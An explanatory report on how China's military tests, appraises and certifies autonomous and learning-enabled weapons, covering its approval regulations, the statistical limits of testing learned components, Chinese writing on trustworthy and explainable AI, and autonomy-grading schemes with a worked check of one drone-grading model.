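# How China's military tests and certifies autonomous and learning-enabled weapons

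## How weapons are approved in China and why learning systems do not fit

Test and appraisal (试验鉴定) is the process by which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests new equipment and officially judges whether it meets its requirements. It was developed for tanks, missiles, radars and ships, whose designers can write down in advance what the machine must do. Chinese developers now also work on weapons containing software that learned its behaviour from data, and nobody can fully describe correct behaviour for such software. PLA institutes, universities and defence companies have published many proposals for testing it, but much less about which of these weapons the PLA has approved and on what evidence.

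Certification here means any official decision that a system meets stated requirements and may enter or stay in service. The rules for such decisions start with regulations that Xi Jinping issued as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. They have 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February 2022, according to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, translated their title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment". Separate regulations govern equipment research. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), the revised version has 49 articles, includes rules on quality control and acceptance procedures, and took effect on 1 March 2025. Both announcements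 only outline the regulations, so the procedural details have to come from the technical standards below them.

### Who orders, tests and approves

The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission is at the top of China's weapons approval system. In an interview published on China's National Day by the PLA's news site, 81.cn (2019), Wang Changqin said the department's creation had strengthened centralised and unified leadership of equipment work. He also spoke of lifelong personal accountability for quality and of a test and appraisal system that would ensure equipment suits real combat.

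The Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department issues China's national military standards, known as GJB (国家军用标准), some of which are not public. Most of the procedure described below comes from two public standards, *Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (2023), a glossary, and *Configuration management* (2022), which governs how engineers freeze and change a design. They show what the PLA prescribes but are not evidence that a particular programme complied.

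Below the department, a military project-management body usually signs the contract as the buyer. It commissions military representatives, whom the PLA posts to industrial regions, to supervise the contractor. The Army, Air Force and Rocket Force each have an equipment department with its own representative bureaus, and several of these bureaus helped draft the standards. The Army's bureau in Chongqing, for instance, drafted *装备检验验收要求* (2023), the Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department standard under which representatives inspect and accept finished equipment.

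Contractors develop and build the equipment and run the first tests on it. Test and appraisal institutions organise the official performance tests, many of which need a test base such as the China Ordnance Test Center at Huayin in Shaanxi province. The glossary also includes civilian laboratories that are independent of both the contractor and the military's own test units. It is less certain how clearly these roles are divided in practice. *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang, 2019), written from inside a PLA unit three years before the 2022 regulations, is a study of how foreign militaries test electronic-warfare equipment. Wang wrote that China's test reform had reached a critical period, and asked for a clearer division of duties between the departments that manage tests and the units that carry them out.

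### One tank, from requirement to service

Before anyone builds a new tank, for example, the military approves the project and sets overall development requirements, including figures for speed, protection and accuracy. A test master plan (试验总案) then specifies what testers will measure, when, and with what resources. Later reviews rely mainly on this plan.

The contractor builds prototypes and puts them through a performance verification test, which checks the design against the required figures. When the results are good enough, the parties freeze the exact design, called a baseline, of the prototypes that will go to the official performance appraisal test. A test and appraisal institution organises that test, and its results count towards approval. *Optimization Method of Improved Equipment Reliability Analysis Test based on Importance Measure* (Dui, Chen and Chen, 2016) illustrates the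 work at this stage. It proposes a way to choose which items of an improved tank to test for reliability and which stresses to apply, so that the test costs less.

The results go to state appraisal (状态鉴定), for which the glossary's English term is "configuration qualification". "State" here means the technical state of the design, not the government. Reviewers decide whether the tank's performance meets the approved requirements and also examine its digital model. A positive decision sets the baseline for a small production batch, which tries out the factory's processes and supplies vehicles for the next test.

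The operational test (作战试验) places the tank in near-combat conditions against an opposing force. Testers check whether it can do its mission, look for its limits in particular kinds of mission, and explore how troops might best use it. This stage is fairly new in China. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment* describes it as newly prescribed and extremely difficult for spacecraft.

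The next stage is fielding finalization (列装定型), the decision closest to what an outsider would call approval. Reviewers weigh performance, combat effectiveness and suitability against the mission. They also check whether Chinese suppliers can deliver the parts securely, whether the factory can maintain quality in mass production, and whether the manuals are good enough for the troops. The glossary refers to "prescribed authority" for this decision but does not name the body that holds it. Some equipment skips this stage, in which case state appraisal sets the baseline for full production.

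Military representatives then accept or reject the tanks that leave the factory. Once units have the tanks, an in-service assessment (在役考核) checks how well they meet the troops' needs in use and maintenance. The glossary lists no separate approval decision for this assessment.

### Intelligent equipment and learned components

Intelligent equipment (智能化装备) is the Chinese term for weapons and military systems that use AI to perceive, decide or act. Brookings' *“AI weapons” in China’s military innovation* observed that Chinese descriptions also use "autonomous" (自主), often for systems developed from existing drones and missiles. The paper could not establish with confidence whether, when or how far the PLA had fielded more autonomous weapons. It counted testing among the organisational problems that China still had to solve, and warned that competition could push the PLA to deploy weapons without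 testing them properly.

The learned component is a more useful unit for testers. It is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the component's outputs match the examples closely enough. A system can have autonomy or a learned component without having both. A drone that flies a fixed route on a hand-written autopilot is autonomous to a degree but contains nothing learned, while an image classifier that only makes suggestions to a human analyst is learned but controls nothing. Most of a missile with a learned target recogniser, including its motor, fuse and airframe, can still be tested in the ordinary way, but the recogniser is hard to test that way.

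### Where the method strains

Appraisal compares a result with a requirement, so the requirement must be written first. NUAA's *试验控制通用要求* (2018), the procedure that Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics applies to tests in its military projects, requires a test's purpose to be already set out in a plan, contract or similar document. A requirement for a gun can fix the range, the target and the permitted spread of shots. For a component that picks out tanks in camera images, the buyer can demand 95% correct identifications, but would also have to specify which images. They might show a tank in snow, in smoke or behind a hedge, a burnt-out hull, or a tractor under a tarpaulin. No list of such scenes is ever complete, and developers use the training examples in place of the missing specification. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled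 Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives a similar reason for the difficulty. An AI system's capability depends on the data that went into it, and traditional test arrangements did not have to deal with that.

Even with a perfect requirement, there would be too many cases to test. If ten conditions matter, such as light, distance, weather and background, and testers allow only five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At a hundred trials a day, testing them all would take about 267 years. Conventional weapons face as many combinations, but testers can skip most of them because the physics is predictable. A gun that shoots straight at minus 40 degrees and at plus 50 will very probably do so at 20, which is why the PLA's performance tests emphasise behaviour at the boundaries. Testers cannot assume the same of a learned recogniser, which can be right at both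 ends of a range and wrong somewhere in the middle.

Chinese engineers have described versions of this problem. *A New Qualitative Measurement Method of Game Situation Cognitive Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that when deep learning is used to help people read a contest between opponents, it introduces uncertainty from both the data and the model itself, so its predictions and decisions can diverge. The paper proposes a way to measure that uncertainty. *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) says that drone swarms' autonomous cooperation and emergence go far beyond what traditional test and evaluation covers. Emergence here means group behaviour that can't be predicted by testing each drone alone.

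A failed test creates a different problem, because Chinese military quality rules require an explanation. The technical half of the procedure, called "zeroing" (归零), has five conditions. Engineers must locate the fault exactly, explain its mechanism, reproduce it, show that the remedy works, and check for the same fault elsewhere. They can meet all five with a cracked gear or a wrong line of code. With a learned component, they can usually reproduce the error by feeding in the same image again, but they struggle to locate the fault or explain its mechanism. The error comes from the joint effect of perhaps millions of weights, none of which is wrong by itself. The usual remedy is to add training examples and train again, which may correct the error without revealing its mechanism.

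The rules on design changes also complicate retraining. Under the Equipment Development Department's configuration standard, a contractor seeking a significant change to an approved design must justify it, submit an application with supporting evidence, and wait for evaluation and approval, in which the buyer and the military representatives take part. If software changes during an official test, the contractor must keep a dedicated record. Under an advisory annex on product variants, a change to a "basic" item, such as the basic structure, calls for new or supplementary appraisal, or for treatment as an adaptation or a new development project. Whether a retrained network counts as such a change is open to interpretation, because the annex was written with physical products in mind.

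These procedures depend on engineers being able to identify what a change affects and keep the old test results for the rest. But retraining may change every weight at once. A recogniser that has learned a new vehicle can get worse at recognising an old one, so the earlier results no longer describe the current component. Performance may also decline without any change to the recogniser, for example if an enemy repaints its vehicles, and a procedure triggered by design changes would not apply. In-service assessment might catch the decline, but only after troops have the weapon.

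Such updates are unlikely to be rare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, argue that software support has grown from an auxiliary service into a core factor in combat effectiveness. If they are right, leaving a weapon's software unchanged to keep its test results valid would make the weapon less effective in combat.

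### How many trials a small failure rate takes

Statistics seems to offer a way round all this. Testers could treat the learned component as a closed box, try it many times and count the failures. Suppose they want to claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to make such a lucky run improbable, with a chance of 5% at most:

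0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 trials without a failure. A programme that can run only 59 live trials, and passes them all, can show at the same confidence level only that the failure rate is below 1 in 20.

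Live tests rarely produce samples of that size. *Study on Grey Characteristic of Electronic Equipment Test System* (Chen and Ke, 2007) was already describing tests of ordinary electronic equipment as short of data, with incomplete information. If each retrained version has to earn its own record, four updates a year would take 11,980 trials without a failure. This creates pressure to replace live trials with simulated ones. *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (Zhong, Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports that digital tests were quicker and cheaper than live ones on a trial platform for one unnamed piece of equipment. Whether a simulated success should count toward the 2,995 depends on how faithful the simulation is.

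The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same probability of failure, and that the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions of use. These assumptions fail in war, when an opponent has every reason to change the conditions. Suppose that one camouflage pattern always defeats the recogniser and appears in 1 of every 10,000 scenes from which the testers draw. The chance that 2,995 trials never include the pattern is 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or about 74%. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which would be correct for their mix of scenes. But an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every vehicle, and the recogniser will fail every time. Firing a second missile with the same network does not help, because the two share the same blind spot and their failures are not independent.

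PLA testers know the general problem from electronic warfare, where one side always adapts its jamming to the other side's radar. Wang argued that testers can judge the effectiveness of such equipment only on a realistic battlefield, and asked for better simulation of enemy equipment and tactics on Chinese ranges. The operational test already includes an opposing force for this reason. An inventive opposing force is more likely than random sampling to find the fatal pattern. But the 95% figure does not apply to such a test, because the formula does not account for an adversary who deliberately looks for the failure.

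## What Chinese military writers mean by trustworthy and explainable AI

Chinese military writers use "trustworthiness" (可信) as a general term for whether people can understand, foresee and overrule a learned component's decisions, and whether the component will keep working when an enemy interferes with it. They want testing to establish these qualities, whereas a long run of successful trials establishes only how often the component fails under the conditions the testers sampled.

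*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, surveys Chinese military writers' views in detail. Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired words such as "weapon" or "deterrence" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 listed no affiliation.

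Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are among Chinese defence experts. He also counted recommendations as signs of a perceived weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, although an author who recommends better sensors may only be seeking funding.

### What the authors worry about

Bresnick's table of concerns about trust lists 20 sample complaints, eight of them about explainability, or how well people can trace and understand why a system gave an output. Some Chinese writers called explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI's development. Others warned of the risks of opaque algorithms in nuclear command and early warning. On controllability, writers worried that humans might not be able to control AI systems completely. Writers also thought AI too unreliable for some military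 uses, and one argued that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

Writers who complained about robustness cited, among other problems, the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a trained model err. Those who wrote about predictability feared accidents and mistakes. Those who wrote about bias worried mainly about image recognition, where a skewed algorithm could raise false alarms.

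Two articles contribute to nine of the 20 complaints. One, by Zeng Zilin, is about the US military's difficulties in applying AI. The other, by Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, is about arms control for lethal autonomous weapons. Some of the apparent Chinese self-criticism may therefore be commentary on foreign programmes and debates.

The authors generally agreed that testing is essential to trust, but several thought China's testing arrangements were inadequate. Some pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. Others complained that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacks standards for them. Authors also found it hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is. Intelligence has no unit of measurement, as speed does, so a developer can claim that a system is highly intelligent and nobody can disprove it.

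Their proposed remedies include standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, simulation frameworks, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Some writers want manufacturers to test every part of a system before the parts are connected, so that a drone would pass its own tests before joining a swarm.

Shortages of data affect testers as well as developers. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors thought its exercises were too small and too mild to substitute for combat. Some warned that even data from a real battle would be hard to label credibly because of confusion and enemy deception. Testing depends on correct labels as much as training does, because a tester checking whether a system can recognize tanks has to know which images show them.

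### Turning the properties into tests

Translation complicates any comparison of these requirements. Bresnick notes that 可解释性 can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability", and 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The second ambiguity affects what testers do, because they might check safety by looking for harm to a weapon's own crew but would check security by trying to break into its software.

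In these complaints, the writers also do not say what a tester should measure. The table below defines each property so that a trial could show that a system lacks it. The tests are illustrations, not PLA requirements.

| Property | Meaning for a learned component | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It does its task under the conditions in the requirement | Count failures in independent trials and compare them with the permitted rate |
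| Robustness | It keeps working under noise, changed conditions or deliberate interference | Make the images worse in measured steps and record how far accuracy falls |
| Predictability | People can tell beforehand what it will do | Show operators a situation, ask them to forecast the response, and score the forecasts |
| Controllability | An operator can redirect or stop it in time | Order it to stop at unannounced moments, including under jamming, and time the response |
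| Explainability | People can trace and understand why it gave an output | Remove the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the output changes |
| Freedom from bias | It does not make far more errors on some kinds of target or scene than on others | Compare error rates for tanks, military trucks and civilian vehicles |

A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. A target-recognition system that always mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank is predictable, because operators soon learn to expect the error, but it is unreliable where such tractors are present. A drone that stops immediately on command is controllable even if nobody can explain why it selected its target.

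Some of the properties also conflict, and the best-known conflict is between performance and transparency. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *可解释AI综述及其在地震科学领域中的应用展望*, a review of explainable AI for earthquake science from Beijing's national data centre for the nuclear test ban. They write that current machine-learning models far outperform traditional methods but usually have more complex structures and lack transparency, which limits their use for decisions in most fields.

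Suppose that an opaque recogniser gets 96 of every 100 images right, and a simpler, more transparent one gets 90. Suppose also that operators catch only one in four of the opaque one's errors, because they cannot see what it was responding to, and three in four of the transparent one's. If operators never overrule a correct answer, the opaque recogniser lets three errors through and the transparent one an average of 2.5, so the transparent one is better with an operator checking. If operators catch only six in ten of the transparent recogniser's errors, four get through and the opaque one is better. Testers therefore need to measure the operator and the machine together. When a fight leaves no time for checking, the opaque recogniser is better because it is more accurate.

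Controllability can conflict with the ability to work under jamming. A drone that waits for permission before each attack is easy to control, but an enemy who jams its radio link can make it useless. Some authors in Bresnick's sample want more autonomy as a way around poor communications. Others fear that losing control of AI systems would raise the risk of escalation.

Civilian bodies in China are working on the same problems. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as basic scientific problems of deep learning. It invites work that combines written rules with learning, aiming for methods that are both accurate and explainable. A guideline on measuring AI, issued by China's market regulator and its planning commission, calls for ways to monitor the internal state of AI systems and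 for measurement standards for trustworthy AI, according to Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026). Both documents set out research plans, so they offer military testers no finished method.

### Methods for explaining a decision

Two papers from 2025 propose technical methods for military tasks. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, aim to help a pilot understand why a drone fighting alongside them did what it did. The drones are controlled by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error in response to rewards.

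The method first uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how events influence one another's probabilities over time, to infer the drone's intentions and find the points on its flight path where it made the important decisions. It then calculates Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to each decision. Finally, the engineers use the results to rebuild the set of inputs the drone's network receives.

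The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among partners. Applied to a network, it measures how much the output changes when an analyst adds one input, averaged over every order in which the analyst could add the inputs. Suppose that a drone decides whether to turn from two inputs, the distance and the bearing of an enemy aircraft. The probability of a turn is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with distance alone, 0.3 with bearing alone and 0.9 with both:

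Distance: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.45

Bearing: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.25

The two contributions add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The pilot learns that distance mattered nearly twice as much as bearing.

Xiong and colleagues report that the rebuilt network performed as well as the original and was much easier to interpret. If so, making a network explainable need not reduce its performance. They checked the explanations by removing inputs in simulation, which tests whether the explanations fit the network. It would take trials with pilots to find out whether the explanations improve their decisions. Rebuilding the inputs also carries a risk, because an input that made little difference against simulated opponents might matter against a real enemy with other tactics.

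*Optimizing Air Defense and Missile Defense Strategies with Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2025) applies explainable AI to defence against a large missile attack. The number of ways to assign interceptors grows exponentially with the number of targets, so the method splits the decision between an upper layer that ranks the targets and a lower layer that decides on the interceptions.

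Liu and colleagues add two standard explanation tools. Grad-CAM shows which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to. LIME explains a single decision by slightly altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to how the output changes. They also feed the resulting signals back into training. This may make the network easier to explain, but it makes the explanations less useful as an independent check, since the network could learn to produce tidy explanations for poor decisions. A tester would want to check the network with a tool that was not used in training.

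Neither paper lists a PLA unit among its authors' affiliations. Both describe methods, and neither sets a requirement a weapon must meet before approval.

Some PLA writers focus on the user instead of the network. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It cites Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who argued that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so users should ask appropriate questions, understand the limits of AI and establish clear accountability. Other writers proposed standard training courses and a library of teaching cases in which people and machines work together.

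Wang and colleagues at RAND also found scholars who worried that AI makes errors no human would make, and that users overlook these errors because they are hard to imagine. Training may help with this danger, which technical explanations can miss. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, raises the related concern that uncertainty remains in every link of command and is now harder to see, even though intelligent technology has made the battlefield more transparent.

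### Effectiveness, authority and law

People can want trustworthy AI for quite different reasons, and would accept different test results. An officer who wants combat effectiveness needs a system that works and that soldiers will use. Authors in Bresnick's sample warned that soldiers would use untrustworthy systems badly or not at all. Such an officer could accept an opaque system if units with it won more mock battles.

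Someone concerned with command authority wants a commander to be able to refuse the machine's advice and to answer for the result. Winning mock battles would not establish this. The relevant test would deliberately give the commander some wrong recommendations and count how many he rejects. This would check for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which the writers Bresnick studied named as a danger.

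Ethical and legal concerns are mainly about who gets hurt. Some authors wrote that AI cannot make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants, and some feared that autonomous systems would attack civilians. A test designed to address these concerns would report wrongful attacks separately, because a good average score can hide them.

Technical writers seem to be motivated mainly by effectiveness. Both papers on explainability deal with combat tasks, and Wang and colleagues at RAND found that the vast majority of the PLA's AI research dealt with weapons, how to coordinate them, and kill chains (the steps from finding a target to destroying it). Legal concerns often come from a different group of writers. Both complaints about controllability in Bresnick's table are based on articles about the legal regulation of AI weapons, published in general academic journals.

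### The argument over AI and commanders

PLA Daily emphasizes command authority much more. One of its articles on the subject, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), says that algorithms are good at fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing large amounts of information, but that understanding complex situations, making value judgments and bearing ultimate responsibility remain human tasks.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted PLA Daily articles explicitly stating that human commanders keep the final authority or responsibility. From more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, he selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of these that stated the position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

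The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of articles affirming the commander's authority rose from 4.7% to 6.1%, which is much smaller than the increase in their number. Lim searched for keywords and nearby phrases and did not classify the articles by hand. He notes that PLA Daily publishes nothing without official authorisation. His counts therefore show the institution's public position but not what officers believe.

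The dispute in 2026 is over whether China's leaders will act on this position. Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul drew on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests for a March article in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Lim, they argue that the leadership does not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI decision aids to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. In January, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remained.

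Lim doubts that such a substitution would work. He found almost no support for it in PLA Daily, whose writers justify human command mainly on operational grounds. They argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim says this language can also serve political purposes, such as protecting the standing of professional officers.

His other objection is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness in reports, and decision aids that draw on those reports will then overstate it too. This is much less of a problem for systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as target recognisers.

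Lim counted some 340 PLA Daily articles that connect AI with training data or data quality, and he cites a warning that narrow training sets can produce systems with "high score, low ability" in evaluations. He found none that connected political pressure on officers with the quality of military data. If Lim is right about the pressure, it could also affect test records when a poor result could hurt a unit or its commander. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, already warn against "fabricated training results".

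The two positions can be reconciled, because a commander can keep the formal right to decide and still approve whatever the machine recommends, particularly if he is inexperienced or short of time. AI would then do most of the judging, although the arrangement would still formally satisfy PLA Daily's principle.

One example of such a decision aid is an AI system tested at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a Turkish news report, researchers compared the system with five senior military experts, who had an average of 12 years' experience, in a simulated beach landing. The system shortened the decision cycle by 43% and recalled critical information with over 90% accuracy under heavy jamming. These figures do not show whether its decisions were sound, or whether an officer could have recognised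 a bad one.

The researchers also acknowledged that the system has no reference point when the commander is new or has no recorded history of decisions. An inexperienced officer corps would therefore get the least help from it. The researchers had trained it for coastal operations and had not yet tested it widely in cities or mountains.

### Whether the PLA cares less about trust than the US military

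Bresnick found that Chinese authors' doubts about AI largely matched the Pentagon's concerns about using untrustworthy AI. He presented his findings as evidence against the view of some Americans that China's military worries less than their own about whether AI is trustworthy. He cited the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an example of that view. Wang and colleagues at RAND later found PLA writers concerned about false outputs, enemy deception, hidden backdoors and users who overlook information that the AI does not show them.

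Other evidence supports the American view. Wang and colleagues at RAND found little in PLA publications about AI acting outside human control or about the risk of escalation. They could not say why. PLA researchers may lack interest in these subjects, discuss them only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian experts.

The two studies seem to disagree about escalation, since most of the scholars whom Bresnick cited thought that new technologies could harm strategic stability. The difference is probably due largely to the sources each study used. Bresnick's search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", and several of the articles he cited on escalation came from foreign-policy journals. The RAND team relied heavily on technical journals about weapons, control and computing, where engineers would have less reason to discuss the causes of war. The studies also cover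 different years, so interest in escalation may have declined, but there is not enough evidence in them to establish that it did.

American attitudes also vary. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the US defence department's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has used too little AI and wants it integrated rapidly. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), published by the US Army War College, argues that the military should pay less attention to the reliability of models and more to how well people and machines work together. Some PLA writers place a similar emphasis on the user.

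The published evidence does not support the claim that Chinese military writers care less about errors, reliability and explainability. The claim has more support on loss of control, but the evidence there is mostly that one set of publications does not discuss it. Neither study shows whether reviewers in China have ever refused a weapon because nobody could explain its decisions.

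## Grading how autonomous a system is

Some of the Chinese writers in Bresnick's sample complained that nobody can measure how "intelligent" a weapon is. Autonomy levels partly address this by grading how much a system can do without human help. A buyer can write a level into a requirement, and testers can use it to choose which abilities to test. *Autonomy Evaluation Methods for the Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2015) adds that grading exposes weaknesses in a design and lets engineers compare a finished vehicle with its design figures. Li worked at the PLA University of Science and Technology.

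### The American models

Chinese researchers often start from two American schemes. The Defense Department's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) presents the older one, a scale of ten "autonomous control levels" adopted by the directors of the US armed services' research laboratories. At level 1 a person guides the aircraft remotely. At level 2 the aircraft diagnoses its own condition in flight, at level 3 it adapts to failures and flight conditions, and at level 4 it replans its own route. Levels 5 to 10 describe aircraft working together, from group coordination up to fully autonomous swarms. A drone that always flies alone therefore can't rise above level 4, however difficult its missions. The roadmap's chart plots aircraft such as Predator and Global Hawk against the levels, but gives no test of which level an aircraft has reached.

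The other scheme, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), came from a group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began sponsoring in 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. It describes this ability along three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's independence from people. Independence alone does not make a system highly autonomous, since even a washing machine needs no help during a wash.

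Each axis has its own measures. One measure of independence is the share of the mission during which an operator has to intervene. At about level 4 on ALFUS's summary scale of 0 to 10, a person approves the system's decisions and interacts with it 36% to 65% of the time. At about level 7, the person only sets strategic goals and interacts with the system 6% to 35% of the time. For the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would meet its objective. In an open field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only five moves in 100 are acceptable, the ratio is 20.

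The group generally agreed that a single number for all three axes would be too simple. A system that scores 5 on every axis and one that scores 7 for mission, 2 for environment and 6 for independence both total 15, yet the second can operate only in easy environments. Li and colleagues also pointed out that the axes are not always independent of each other, so merging them requires a complicated model.

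### Five grades for a ground-attack drone

In *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV*, Yan and Liu (2023), of the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, present a model for grading the autonomy of ground-attack drones. They object that the American scales follow the development of technology and pay too little attention to whether a drone can carry out a mission. They also find the levels too coarse and say that existing schemes do not explain how to turn general principles into indicators that someone can score.

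Their own scheme has 19 indicators in five groups:

- Perception covers awareness of the situation, perception of the environment, target detection and the merging of information from different sensors.
- Planning and decision covers mission planning, understanding of instructions, tactical decisions and adaptation to the environment.
- Combat execution covers flight, penetration of defences, ground attack, data links and survival.
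- Safety management covers the drone's monitoring of its own faults, and its resistance to jamming and deception.
- Learning covers teamwork with people, training, memory of past behaviour and networking.

A drone's total out of 100 places it in one of five grades.

| Grade | Score | Mission | Example of what the drone can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | Simple planned mission, alone | Carry out a pre-programmed plan |
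| II | Over 25, up to 50 | Complex planned mission, alone | Attack and then assess the damage |
| III | Over 50, up to 75 | Mission replanned in real time, alone | Change its route and avoid some threats |
| IV | Over 75, up to 90 | Mission shared among several drones | Follow tactical decisions from a lead drone |
| V | Over 90 | Fully autonomous swarm | Take part in decisions spread across the swarm |

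Yan and Liu say the first three grades match what existing single drones can do, and they call the last two reasonable ideas of what groups of drones might do. They write that the final decision belongs to people even at the highest grade.

### Weights from experts and from data

The 19 indicators have different weights. Yan and Liu calculate one set of weights from expert opinion and another from data on the drones, then combine the two.

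The expert weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, a common method for turning comparisons into weights. Experts compare the indicators two at a time, and aᵢⱼ records how many times more important indicator i is than indicator j. People often contradict themselves in such comparisons. An expert might say that perception is twice as important as planning, that planning is three times as important as safety, and that perception is four times as important as safety. The first two answers imply that the third should be six. The usual method checks for such contradictions and sends the comparisons back for revision. Yan and Liu instead replace each comparison with the nearest consistent value:

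cᵢⱼ = (1/n) × Σₖ (lg aᵢₖ − lg aⱼₖ)

a*ᵢⱼ = 10^cᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of indicators and lg is the logarithm to base 10. In the example, the three answers of 2, 3 and 4 become about 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58, which are consistent because 1.75 × 2.62 ≈ 4.58. The weights are 56% for perception, 32% for planning and 12% for safety. Adjusting the answers this way saves work, but it also removes a sign that the experts may not have a settled view of what matters.

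The data weights come from entropy, which here measures how evenly a quantity is divided. The calculation takes each drone's share yᵢⱼ of the total score on indicator j. With n drones, the entropy is:

Hⱼ = −(1/ln n) × Σᵢ yᵢⱼ ln yᵢⱼ

If all the drones score the same on an indicator, H is 1 and the indicator doesn't distinguish them. The ordinary formula therefore makes an indicator's weight proportional to 1 − H. The three drones in the paper score 0.84, 0.56 and 0.40 on situational awareness, which gives 1 − H ≈ 0.041. Their survival scores of 0.81, 0.71 and 0.60 are much closer together and give about 0.0067. Awareness should therefore get about six times the weight of survival, and the paper's table does list weights of 9.5% for awareness and 1.5% for survival.

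Yan and Liu say that they improved this formula, because small differences in entropy can produce large differences in weight when H is close to 1. Their version is:

wⱼ = (ΣₖHₖ + 1 − 2Hⱼ) / Σⱼ(ΣₖHₖ + 1 − 2Hⱼ)

With 19 indicators, the sum of the entropies is so much larger than the differences between them that the improved formula would give every indicator a weight of about 5% on the paper's data. The published weights range from 1.5% to 9.9%. The ordinary formula closely reproduces them from the paper's scores, so they seem to come from that formula rather than the improved one meant to replace it.

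To combine the two sets, the paper treats them as players in a game and looks for the mixture that minimises their total distance from it. If w₁ is the list of expert weights and w₂ the list of data weights, the shares α₁ and α₂ follow from two equations:

α₁(w₁·w₁) + α₂(w₁·w₂) = w₁·w₁

α₁(w₂·w₁) + α₂(w₂·w₂) = w₂·w₂

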